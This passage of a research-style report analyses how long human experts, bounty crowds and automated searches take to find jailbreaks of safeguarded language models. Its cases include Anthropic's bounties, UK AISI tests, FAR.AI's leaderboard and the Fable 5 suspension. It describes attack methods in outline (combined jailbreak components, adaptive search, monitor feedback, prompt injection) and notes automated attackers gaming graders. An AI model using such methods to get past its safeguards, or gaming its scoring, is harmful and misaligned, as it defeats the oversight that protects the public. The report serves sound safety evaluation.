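Cunningham and colleagues point out that 30 hours is the longest minimum discovery time for any of the systems. But the minimum tends to be longer when testers find fewer attacks. If attacks took 33 hours to find on average, with times following the constant-rate model, the fastest of 13 would take about 2.5 hours on average and the fastest of five about 6.6. A system with only one discovered attack would have an average minimum of 33 hours without being any stronger. Cunningham and colleagues caution that measures other than the discovery rate depend much more on how much testing a system received.

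The times are more useful for judging how long a tester needs. Testers in the first bounty averaged about 26 hours each, slightly less than the shortest of the four times. Under the constant-rate model, a capable tester who stopped after 26 hours would have a 62% chance of finding an attack that takes 27 hours on average, but only a 23% chance of finding one that takes 100.

For some attacks the chance may be close to zero, because nothing succeeds until the tester has put in a minimum amount of work. Anthropic estimated that each of the four people or teams who passed all eight levels of the public challenge needed at least 33 hours, and that the average was 50. After getting seven answers, all four needed at least three more hours to get the eighth. The first bounty's prototype was stricter than any of these systems, so a universal jailbreak of it would probably have taken longer. Few of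 the bounty's testers can have worked long enough to find one, unless some worked far more than the average.

Discovery times also leave out the hours worked by testers who found nothing. The successful tester found the production system's vulnerability in 30 hours, but the cohort as a whole worked 1,736 hours for that one find. Thirty hours is closer to what a developer should expect from a skilled, lucky attacker, while 1,736 hours is closer to what people with the cohort's mix of skills would need. With only one find, the 95% interval for the cohort's discovery rate runs from one per 310 hours to one per 69,000 hours.

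Red-teamers in the production campaign found no universal jailbreaks in 1,736 hours, which gives a 95% upper limit on the discovery rate of one per 580 hours. Five people working full-time would reach 580 hours in about three weeks. The first bounty's limit was one per 1,570 hours, so the production campaign rules out less, although it tested a far more practical defence with better incentives. The two-stage campaign also ended without a jailbreak that answered every question in about as much detail as an unguarded model would, but experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in that system.

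## Comparisons: different attackers against the same safeguards

Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that outside experts found universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's two-stage system, but needed substantial effort and automated tools. The system's bounty had ended without producing one, so anyone who looked only at that result could easily have concluded that attackers couldn't find a universal jailbreak.

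This is the most direct comparison available between a bounty and other attackers, but little about it is public. Cunningham and colleagues don't say who the experts were, how many took part, how long they worked or what inside information they had. They also don't say how many jailbreaks the experts found or how detailed the answers were. In their acknowledgements, they thank the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, for attacking "various versions" of the system, but they don't link any of these groups to this result.

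Both groups seem to have faced the same standard, though this isn't certain. The footnote is attached to the statement that no jailbreak in the bounty worked on all eight questions, which suggests that the experts were held to that standard too. But Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a strategy that works on a majority of the target queries in a domain. By that definition the bounty's testers also found universal jailbreaks, because each of their five high-risk vulnerabilities worked on at least six of the eight questions. If the footnote uses the looser definition, the experts may have done no better.

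If the experts did go further because they had better tools, that would be worrying, since criminals can build or buy tools too. An advantage from inside information would be less worrying, because ordinary users would need longer without it. If the experts went further because they worked longer, that would support the earlier argument that bounty testers stop too soon. Anthropic could publish both groups' hours, tools and access without revealing anything about the attacks.

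The bounty on the production system that followed also ended without a universal jailbreak, after about a third as many queries. Cunningham and colleagues don't say whether outside experts attacked that version. Experts had already found a universal jailbreak in the earlier system after a larger campaign had found none, so this result is weak evidence that the production system has no universal jailbreak.

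### How long experts take

In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. It said these attacks reliably drew out prohibited information, with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. This is a tougher standard for a jailbreak than the half-detail rule in Anthropic's bounties.

The institute also compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first and more than 7 hours to break the second, roughly 40 times as long. The two attacks performed about equally well. For this comparison, the institute measured how often the model complied, and it cautions that compliance doesn't show whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could use it. It expects a novice would take far longer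 to develop a similar attack.

These are only two data points, and they measure different kinds of work. The 10 minutes were spent finding and applying a weakness that was already public, and the 7 hours developing a new jailbreak. If the developer of the first system had patched the public weakness a week earlier, the expert might have needed hours. Part of the increase therefore reflects which attacks happened to be public at the time.

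Luck could also account for some of the difference. Under the constant-rate model, a single success after 7 hours is consistent with an average time of about 2 to 280 hours (a 95% interval). The 95% interval for the ratio of the two average times runs from about 1.1 to 1,600. The second system was probably harder to break, but we can't tell from these numbers whether it was twice as hard or hundreds of times as hard.

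The institute's experts have found equally large differences between systems of the same age, and even within one system. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the team's work, gives these approximate times:

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, different kinds of request | 10 minutes for other harmful requests | 5 hours for biological misuse |
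| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

The attacker's access to the model also matters. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about as quick to break as the worst-defended closed models. Users of open-weight models can disable separate classifiers, and the developer can't patch copies it doesn't host.

The kind of request tested matters most when interpreting a bounty. Anthropic's classifier bounties covered requests about CBRN weapons, and developers have defended biology especially heavily. If testers find no jailbreak there, that is no evidence that the same model would resist a request for malware. The UK AI Security Institute found that, even within one category, models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

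More capable models aren't much harder to jailbreak. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, with their resistance to attacks from its public competition with Gray Swan. Those scores explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the large improvements in resistance to companies' deliberate investment in safeguards.

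Davies also calls time "a pretty rough metric". One problem is that the experts improve with practice. If they worked twice as fast as they did two years ago, a system that still took them 7 hours would be twice as strong as one that took 7 hours then, so their times would understate how much defences have improved. But anyone who learns from their methods can also work faster, so a falling time would still be bad news for a developer.

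In a more recent cybersecurity test, UK AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had provided, including in longer tasks where the model acts as an agent, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A configuration problem then kept the institute from verifying OpenAI's fix.

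Six or seven hours is a tiny fraction of the totals that developers report from bounties, but those totals combine all participants' hours. One specialist could jailbreak a system in a day even if it had withstood 1,000 hours of attempts in a bounty.

### Opposite results for GPT-5.6

Two tests of the safeguards on GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026, seem to disagree. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a technical report from FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship version. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing up to launch, often within hours.

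Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program chose 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one domain. To save money, the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain, and then on 24 others if it had worked on at least half of the eight. Only attacks that again worked at least half the time were tried on the full set.

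The two tests differed in almost every respect:

| | UK AI Security Institute | Timm and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When | Several rounds before launch | Week of 13 July, after launch |
| Domains reported | Cyber | Cyber and four kinds of weapon |
| Access | Grey-box, with the monitor's reasoning, the exact policy wording and live classifier labels | OpenAI's public programming interface |
| Attacks | Revised over several rounds with live feedback | 1,500, all fixed in advance |
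| Tasks | Included long tasks with the model as an agent | Chat answers, some with a scripted follow-up |
| Universal means | Threshold not published | At least 75% of 72 requests in a domain |
| Result | Found in every round | None found |

The results overlap only on cyber, because OpenAI doesn't report what the institute found in biology. FAR.AI also attacked a later version of the safeguards, because by launch OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks that the institute reported. According to OpenAI, the institute still expected further red-teaming to find similar jailbreaks. Neither test covers the updated GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI released in August, although OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* describes the same set of safeguards.

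So the results are compatible. Most likely, GPT-5.6's safeguards resist combinations of familiar attacks but are vulnerable to skilled people who can adapt and see how the monitor responds. The same seems to be true of GPT-5.5. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak of that model either, though they may also have tested it after OpenAI's fix.

The institute's finding is still relevant to real attackers, even though they lack grey-box access. Inside information shortens the search for a jailbreak, but someone without it may be able to use the jailbreak once it has been found. The result is therefore strong evidence that such jailbreaks existed, but much weaker evidence of how long an outsider would need to find one. A developer could measure that time by giving inside information to only half of a group of similar experts and comparing how long each half takes.

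### What the $14,200 estimate means

Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists, would cost more than $14,200. They found none, so this is a statistical lower limit based on the 3/n rule. After 1,000 random attacks have failed, up to about 3 in 1,000 attacks from the same pool could still work. At that rate, an attacker would have to test about 333 on average. Multiplying that number by the cost of each test gives a lower limit in dollars.

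The limit depends heavily on the size of the test. Timm and colleagues give the same limit for every combination of model and domain in which random search found nothing, including biology for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models that did worst overall. The limit therefore can't show that GPT-5.6 Sol is better defended in biology than those two.

It is also a limit on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If the average were exactly $14,200, someone who spent a tenth of that would have about a 10% chance of success.

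The estimate may be too high even as an average. Timm and colleagues calculate costs for two kinds of attacker, one who tests every attack in full and one who first tries each attack on a few requests. The second approach was about 5 to 11 times cheaper on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the limit for GPT-5.6 Sol is $14,200 for both. If trying a few requests first cut the cost by the same factor there, the limit would be about $1,300 to $3,100.

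The researchers checked their automatic grader against human judgements of 600 answers and found that it missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. If it missed that share of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fail the 75% test. In biology the grader missed a third, so even an attack that worked on every request would average 67%. This may help explain why random search found no universal biological jailbreaks of the weaker models. The grader's errors probably fall mostly on borderline answers, since hundreds of attacks in other domains passed. They are unlikely to explain the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, because human reviewers found no successful jailbreaks in a random sample of 100 attempts on its predecessor.

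Above all, the estimate covers only attackers who use FAR.AI's tools as FAR.AI did. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses because they cost more to run, but acknowledged that they can be particularly effective against the most robust systems. Its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls the results "a floor, not a clean bill of health" and says FAR.AI deliberately held some attacks back.

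The method has an advantage over a bounty for comparing models, because it uses the same attacks on every model. The cohort of attackers can't change between campaigns, as it did between Anthropic's campaigns. Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5, at an average of $58 each, and 18 of Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $278 each. A gap between those results and none is far too large for chance or grading errors to explain. The gap also matters for misuse, because an attacker who fails against one model can try another.

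### What an expert adds to random search

The two sets of attacks in FAR.AI's test also allow a comparison between an expert and blind chance:

| Model | Random attacks that were universal (of 1,000) | Expert's attacks that were universal (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (2%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's attacks succeeded 12 times as often as the random ones on Grok 4.5 and about 26 times as often on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also worked across several domains more often. However, both sets succeeded most on the same combinations of model and domain. Across the ten combinations (two models and five domains), their success rates had a correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert made better use of weaknesses that random search had already exposed, rather than finding different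 ones.

On the two strongest models, expertise made no difference to the count, but the UK institute's results suggest that expert attackers still matter when a defence is good. FAR.AI's expert had to choose from the same catalogue as the program, spread the choices evenly over 23 basic strategies, and fix every attack in advance. The expert could therefore use knowledge of what usually works but couldn't invent a new attack or respond to a failure, which are probably the abilities that matter most against a strong defence.

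### Crowds and programs on the same defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with human and automated attackers that could adapt. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks, but the researchers broke most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. The contest for human attackers covered prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in something the model reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user's wishes.

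More than 500 people entered the contest, which had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They beat every challenge. The top scorer won $8,000, and the shortest successful attack on each challenge earned $200, which rivals could take by finding a shorter one. Unlike a bounty with a payout threshold, the $200 prizes gave people a reason to keep working after their first success, but they rewarded shorter attacks rather than more harmful ones.

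On 29 scenarios, Nasr and colleagues could compare the contestants with an automated search in which a language model kept revising its attacks:

| Attacker | Share of scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All contestants together | 100% |
| Best contestant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search, up to 800 queries per scenario | 69% |
| The other two contestants who tried all 29 | Less than 69% |

The crowd's perfect score is less impressive because a scenario counted as broken if anyone succeeded, and hundreds of people may have tried it. If 100 people each had an independent 5% chance, at least one would succeed 99% of the time. The search ran only once on each scenario, and Nasr and colleagues think more runs would have helped it considerably. If each run had an independent 69% chance on every scenario, two runs would break about 90% of them. But more runs would not help if the search failed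 on the same nine scenarios every time.

The best contestant did only slightly better than the automated search, breaking about two more scenarios. Only three contestants tried all 29 scenarios, and contestants put different amounts of effort into different scenarios. The contest is good evidence that a large crowd can find attacks that one automated run misses, but not that a typical skilled person is better than a program.

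The study also bears on FAR.AI's decision to leave out adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, behind seven different defences. A standard fixed attack never succeeded against any of them, while the adaptive search succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases, depending on the defence. FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks are a much harder test than one standard attack, and jailbreaks aren't the same as prompt injections. Still, a defence that stops a fixed attack every time can do badly against an attacker who adapts.

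### When automation can replace people

Automated testing is already better than human red-teaming for checking whether known jailbreaks still work. A program can run the same tests on every model and repeat them after each update, which a bounty cannot do. People would find this work tedious and do it inconsistently.

For finding new attacks, the evidence from GPT-5.6 favours using both human red-teamers and automated search. OpenAI used more than 700,000 Nvidia A100 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of steps. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, and on none after OpenAI added further protections.

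The UK institute's experts, working over several rounds, found universal jailbreaks that allowed long tasks in finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI doesn't give success rates for these jailbreaks, and the experts may have used automated tools themselves, so we can't conclude that humans did better than automated attacks. But the outside experts were clearly still useful despite a very large automated search. Four private organisations also attacked the safeguards for more than a month, using both human and automated methods, and OpenAI says it fixed everything they found before launch.

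People's remaining advantage over automated attacks may be new ideas. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategies among those their automated search tried, whereas the UK institute's 7-hour attack required a new jailbreak. This advantage may not last, because far more capable models are now available than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the 2025 model that Nasr and colleagues used to revise the attacks. OpenAI has since trained a model, GPT-Red, specifically to discover new attack strategies, and in August 2026 described it as particularly strong at prompt injection. In February 2026 the UK institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

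Automated attackers, like bounty testers, exploit the grading. Nasr and colleagues found that one of their programs earned high scores with attacks that revealed nothing about the defence, and they checked every reported success by hand. Testers in Anthropic's first bounty padded their answers to satisfy the rubric. A program can exploit a bad scoring rule thousands of times faster than a person can, which can waste an entire automated campaign. Even if programs come to write all the attacks, people will probably need to check for some time whether the successes are real.

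To find out when automation is enough, a developer could run an automated search on a system until it stops finding anything, then give experts the same access to that system and a fixed budget. If the experts repeatedly found nothing more, across several systems, the developer could reasonably rely on automation for most of its testing. The experts would need good tools, because the strongest real attackers will combine skill with automation, as the experts who broke Anthropic's two-stage system did.

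For now, organisations continue to use human attackers alongside automated ones, and Gray Swan's contests were still part of current practice in October 2026.

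## Observation after release: Claude Fable 5 in 2026

Once a model is public, people the developer never recruited can attack it too. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and said that a bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. On 12 June the US government restricted access because of a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic took the model offline, so the public had less than four days to test its original safeguards. The model returned on 1 July with an improved classifier.

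### What the 1,000 hours covered

Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5 but has extra safeguards. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

Most of the 1,000 hours went into attacking Opus 4.8, not Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a public and a private competition, both run with Gray Swan. The public competitors attacked Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards, with the same classifier but a different probe. By 5 June they had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believed took "on the order of 1,000 hours". Anthropic's launch announcement gave a firmer figure of "over 1,000 hours", which may include the private competition. By the 3/T rule, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak puts the 95% upper limit on the rate of discovery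 at one per 333 hours, or about one a week for eight people working full-time.

The private competitors attacked Fable 5 itself, and none of their 2,000 submissions succeeded. But the public competition had only two successes in 100,000 attempts, both on single, fairly simple tasks. At that rate, 2,000 attempts would produce no success 96% of the time, so if a submission is comparable to an attempt, the private result adds very little evidence. Anthropic then moved the private testers to hourly pay to keep them engaged, because the task was so difficult. The stopping model would predict this problem with engagement among people who earn nothing until they succeed.

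Anthropic also listed several ways the competitions were easier on the defence than real use would be. Competitors had no access to the programming interface, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could rewind, completed 5% of a set of short cyber tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards.

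The UK AI Security Institute tested the final launch version of the cyber safeguards and got further than the competitors. Within a few hours, its staff found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions on subjects such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably through a whole long one. The institute was still testing at launch. It warned that these times don't measure the relative strength of the safeguards, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

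Contractors, who mostly tested Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, had mixed results. Trajectory Labs got the model to exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser. The firm had developed its method on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours on a ransomware task and failed, and a third firm, ALICE, couldn't get the model to complete any task.

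Anthropic wrote in the same document that it expected the classifiers to survive "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". This claim is much more modest than "over 1,000 hours" suggests, and the experts' early results roughly fit it.

### From launch to suspension

Shortly after the launch, Pliny the Liberator, who had declined to compete in Anthropic's 2025 challenge, claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's restrictions. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny published screenshots and said they had obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation.

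Criminals were interested in Fable 5 too. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) records that on 10 June, one day after the launch, a Russian-language user of a dark-web forum claimed to have extracted and bypassed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The claim is weak, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts and doesn't treat revealing them as a cybersecurity risk. But it came from someone whom no bounty programme would knowingly have admitted.

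*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), published six days after the launch, tested both models at a scale the bounty had not allowed. It reports hundreds of thousands of automated attempts covering 7,826 harmful requests, with three other models voting on every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed disguises almost never worked, but attacks that adapted to the model's responses still succeeded on some requests. The requests covered ten kinds of harm, so some of the successes may involve subjects that Fable 5's new classifiers do not cover.

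The finding that mattered most came from researchers at Amazon, whom Anthropic doesn't name among its pre-launch testers. Anthropic later confirmed that they had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June Anthropic received a directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The programmer Simon Willison, whose script tested the connection every minute, recorded the first failure at 9:59 pm (Willison, 2026).

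### Three separate questions

The argument that followed ran together whether anyone had bypassed a safeguard, whether the bypass was universal, and whether it gave help that people couldn't get elsewhere. The answers differ from one finding to the next:

| Finding | Safeguard bypassed? | Universal? | Help unavailable elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition, two successes | Yes, on Opus 4.8 | No | Not reported; the tasks were simple |
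| Trajectory Labs | Yes, on Opus 4.8 | No | Not reported |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | Depends on the definition | Not reported |
| Pliny | Disputed | Not demonstrated | No, according to Anthropic |
| Amazon | Yes, though some say it shouldn't count | No, according to Anthropic | Not in the examples tested |

### Whether anyone bypassed a safeguard

Anthropic denied that Pliny had jailbroken Fable 5's safety systems. A spokesperson told SecurityWeek that Pliny had only coaxed the model past its own refusals, which is possible with nearly all language models. The strongest protections are classifiers that run separately and keep working when the model stops refusing. Anthropic also found that some of the published answers hadn't come from Fable 5. This is plausible because the product hands flagged requests to another model, and a user who wants to prove a jailbreak has to rule out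 that the other model wrote the answer.

Still, Anthropic was using a narrow meaning of "jailbreak". Refusal training is also a safeguard, and it may be the main one on subjects the new classifiers don't cover, such as psychological manipulation. If Pliny's answers on those subjects were real and the model should have refused, Pliny bypassed a safeguard, though not the one Anthropic had tested for 1,000 hours. Outsiders often used the word in this wider sense. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, for example, titled a post *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*.

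Anthropic accepted that the method Amazon found had bypassed the safeguards, but some of the company's defenders went further in defending the model. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and said the company wasn't paying her. In her account, which Willison quotes, Fable 5 refused one request and then complied with another that was ordinary defensive work, and the researchers did further steps by hand. She called this "the model working as intended" and argued that removing the capability would make the model worse at fixing bugs.

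On the other side, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* pointed out that Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to block searches for vulnerabilities. The model had refused, but the researchers still got what they wanted. If a developer wants credit for a wide safety margin, it is fair to count breaches of that margin.

Moussouris seems to have been right about the drawback of closing the gap. Anthropic's new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. By September Anthropic had changed the rule. Its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, says all users may search source code for vulnerabilities, though not compiled programs. So part of what Amazon's researchers obtained in June, and the government treated as a security concern, would no longer have counted as a bypass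 three months later.

### Whether any bypass was universal

Nobody has published evidence that Amazon's method worked on a broad range of cyberattacks. Anthropic called the method narrow and said no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak.

The directive gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders have to infer its reasoning. The best argument for its position is that universality is the wrong test of a jailbreak in cybersecurity, because an attacker may need only one serious flaw in widely used software. On that view, a jailbreak's narrowness is little reassurance until someone has established what it lets an attacker do.

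The institute's early jailbreak is a bigger problem for the claim that there was no universal jailbreak than anything that emerged after the launch. It worked on single questions in more than one area of offensive cybersecurity, which may make it universal under the institute's own definition. Anthropic used a stricter standard for Fable 5, under which a universal jailbreak had to unblock most or all cyber tasks at once. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that outside organisations had found no universal jailbreak "on long-form agentic tasks so far", meaning long jobs that the model carries out step by step. It added that the institute had made progress towards one.

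The stricter standard is reasonable for cyberattacks, since a model that can run much of an attack by itself is more dangerous than one that answers questions about it. But the short version of the claim left out the qualification about long tasks. Someone who read only "no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours" wouldn't have guessed that government experts had a fairly broad jailbreak for single questions within hours.

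### Whether the help was available elsewhere

Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, which is small and much older. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no capability unique to Mythos-class models.

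However, the tasks were easy. According to Moussouris, the researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. A task that every model can do can't show whether a bypass also unlocks abilities that only the strongest model has. The gap between models is very large on harder work. In Anthropic's tests without safeguards, Mythos 5 wrote a full working exploit in 88.4% of attempts on a set of Firefox vulnerabilities, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. If Amazon's method gave access to even part of that ability, the government was right to worry.

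To find out, researchers would need to use the method on difficult code with unpublished flaws and compare the results with those of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 did no better than Opus 4.8, the method would be harmless in the sense that matters. Anthropic doesn't describe such a test. It does say that researchers at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

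The published evidence favours Anthropic's position on the examples, but it is still unclear how widely the technique works. The government could fairly say that, three days after the release, it had to act before anyone could settle this. But the suspension lasted 18 days and took the model away from a very large number of people, including defenders who used it to fix software. The severity of the response is also weak evidence of the severity of the jailbreak. Axios, in a piece that Willison discusses, attributed the decision partly to a clash of personalities between Anthropic and the administration.

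### What the bounty could have caught

The launch claim was about universal jailbreaks, so the narrow jailbreak that caused alarm in Washington did not contradict it. The bounty recorded two narrow attacks, but its tasks were limited to exploiting vulnerabilities, building ransomware and worms, and breaking into a target system. A tester who had only got Fable 5 to point out known flaws in some code would have completed none of these tasks and would have had no reason to submit the result.

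Not paying for every breach of the safety margin was sensible in a campaign about serious attacks, because doing so would have brought in many reports of little consequence. But it meant that Anthropic launched with no public figure for how often people could breach the margin, and had to argue about the first prominent case from scratch.

Anthropic has since opened a programme on HackerOne where researchers can submit any potential cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 for review. If it published the number of valid reports at each severity level, readers would have a rough picture of the narrow jailbreaks as well, and would be less likely to read "no universal jailbreak" as "no jailbreak", as much of the coverage in June seems to have done.

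### Whether later findings contradict the claim

The original claim was that one campaign found no universal jailbreak, and that will remain true whatever happens later. The more interesting question is whether anyone has found one since.

On 30 June Anthropic wrote that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, and that expert researchers were still trying. By then the public had used the model for only about three days. Fable 5 also came back with a different classifier, so evidence since July applies to the changed system.

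Claims of new jailbreaks resumed almost at once. Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026) repeated what it called online rumours, based on a thread in which the security researcher Vitto Rivabella reported another successful jailbreak. A social media thread is weak evidence even for a narrow bypass, and Anthropic's later statements neither confirm nor refute Rivabella's claim. Companies that sell security testing made claims too. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for generative AI, said it already had eleven jailbreaks of Fable 5 when Amazon's made the news. Yet before the launch, one of Anthropic's partners had tried 30 public techniques on harmful cyber questions, and none had worked. 0DIN's eleven may concern other subjects, or 0DIN may count some results as successes that the partner wouldn't.

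FAR.AI's test in mid-July found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 among its 1,500 fixed attacks.

In September Anthropic made a different claim from June's. It said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak of Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or a third model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to discover and easy to turn into an attack. A universal jailbreak that a specialist spent months developing and kept confidential would score zero for discoverability and might not qualify as critical. The new wording is arguably closer to what matters for public safety, but it leaves open whether anyone, including the UK institute, has found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 since June.

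The tests of Fable 5.1 are the closest thing to a follow-up, because Fable 5 and 5.1 were about equally robust against Anthropic's automated attacker. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours testing Fable 5.1, sent over 6,500 requests and found no universal jailbreak. It reported 11 candidate breaks on single tasks, but Anthropic reviewed them and decided that all 11 consisted of help that its policy allows. In four of these sessions, the testers still got a working exploit, with a less capable model supplying the critical parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as much on their own, but it doesn't report having tested this.

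So no published finding contradicts the launch claim. The evidence will probably not improve much, because attackers have newer targets. Fable 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on that model too.

### Attacks that nobody reports

Release exposes a model to attackers that a bounty leaves out. Within a week, Fable 5 had faced a famous jailbreaker who dislikes Anthropic's terms, a dark web forum user, a large automated study and, at some point, a research team at one of the world's biggest technology companies. They also attacked the real product, including the hand-over to Opus 4.8, rather than a similar set of safeguards on another model.

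Publicly known jailbreaks are a biased sample of those people have found. People can gain fame by announcing a jailbreak early, and security companies have services to sell, so weak claims spread quickly. Strong attacks may go unreported, because a criminal who discloses one loses the use of it, and others may withhold theirs for money or out of caution. If five people each have a universal jailbreak, and each has an independent 20% chance of publishing or reporting it, there is a 33% chance that nobody else hears of any of them.

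The number of failed attempts is also missing. Three bypasses found in a month could be three successes among 300 serious attackers or among 30,000, and the defence would be a hundred times as strong in the second case. Anthropic could at least try to estimate the number from the 30 days of traffic it keeps. Counting blocked requests wouldn't be enough, because the classifiers intervened in just under 5% of sessions at launch, and many of those users were presumably doing nothing wrong.

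Anthropic can also search the same records for successful jailbreaks that nobody reported. After Pliny's claim, it reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce dangerous content. The strength of that evidence depends on how often such a review would detect a real success, and an attack that evades the classifiers may well evade a review that relies on similar models. Anthropic could measure the detection rate by having its own red-teamers use working jailbreaks from ordinary accounts. If the reviewers caught 18 out of 20, a month with no detected attacks would be good evidence that there had been few, but it would be very weak evidence if they caught only two.

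## From test results to claims about future attacks

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before seeing any evidence from real use, so it has to turn a red-team result into a claim about unknown attackers and attacks that may not exist yet. In their May 2025 safety case, Clymer and colleagues complain that even large red-teaming exercises are hard to connect to such decisions. They follow a hypothetical developer from recruiting a red team to estimating the risk.

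### From red team to risk estimate

The developer wants to show that its safeguards keep the expected harm from one kind of misuse of its assistant below a stated limit. Experts write a set of harmful requests covering each stage of the misuse. They keep these requests from the people who build the safeguards, so that nobody can tune the classifiers to the test.

The red team consists of bounty participants, who bring a wider range of approaches, and contractors with a record of evading safeguards. The participants earn money only for requests they get the AI model to fulfil. The contractors get a flat wage plus a bonus for raising the risk score, which is the amount of risk the developer estimates from their results using a separate risk model. The score depends partly on how fast they succeed, so contractors would earn more by understating their hours. The developer should therefore take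 the hours from its logs.

Testers work under easier conditions than a real novice would. They may send any input, take the requests in any order, and submit an answer every five minutes, receiving a score each time. A real novice needs the answers in the order the work requires and gets no scores.

The developer plots each tester's fulfilled requests against the hours spent, adding time for the account bans the tester would have received. It then combines and extrapolates these curves to estimate E(r), the time an attacker needs to get r requests past the safeguards.

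The next step assumes that safeguards only slow attackers down. Someone who would make Q requests a day to an unguarded model has r answers after r/Q days, or after r/Q + E(r) days if the model has safeguards. Clymer and colleagues assume that the chance of success is the same at those two moments:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

The expected harm per year is then

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

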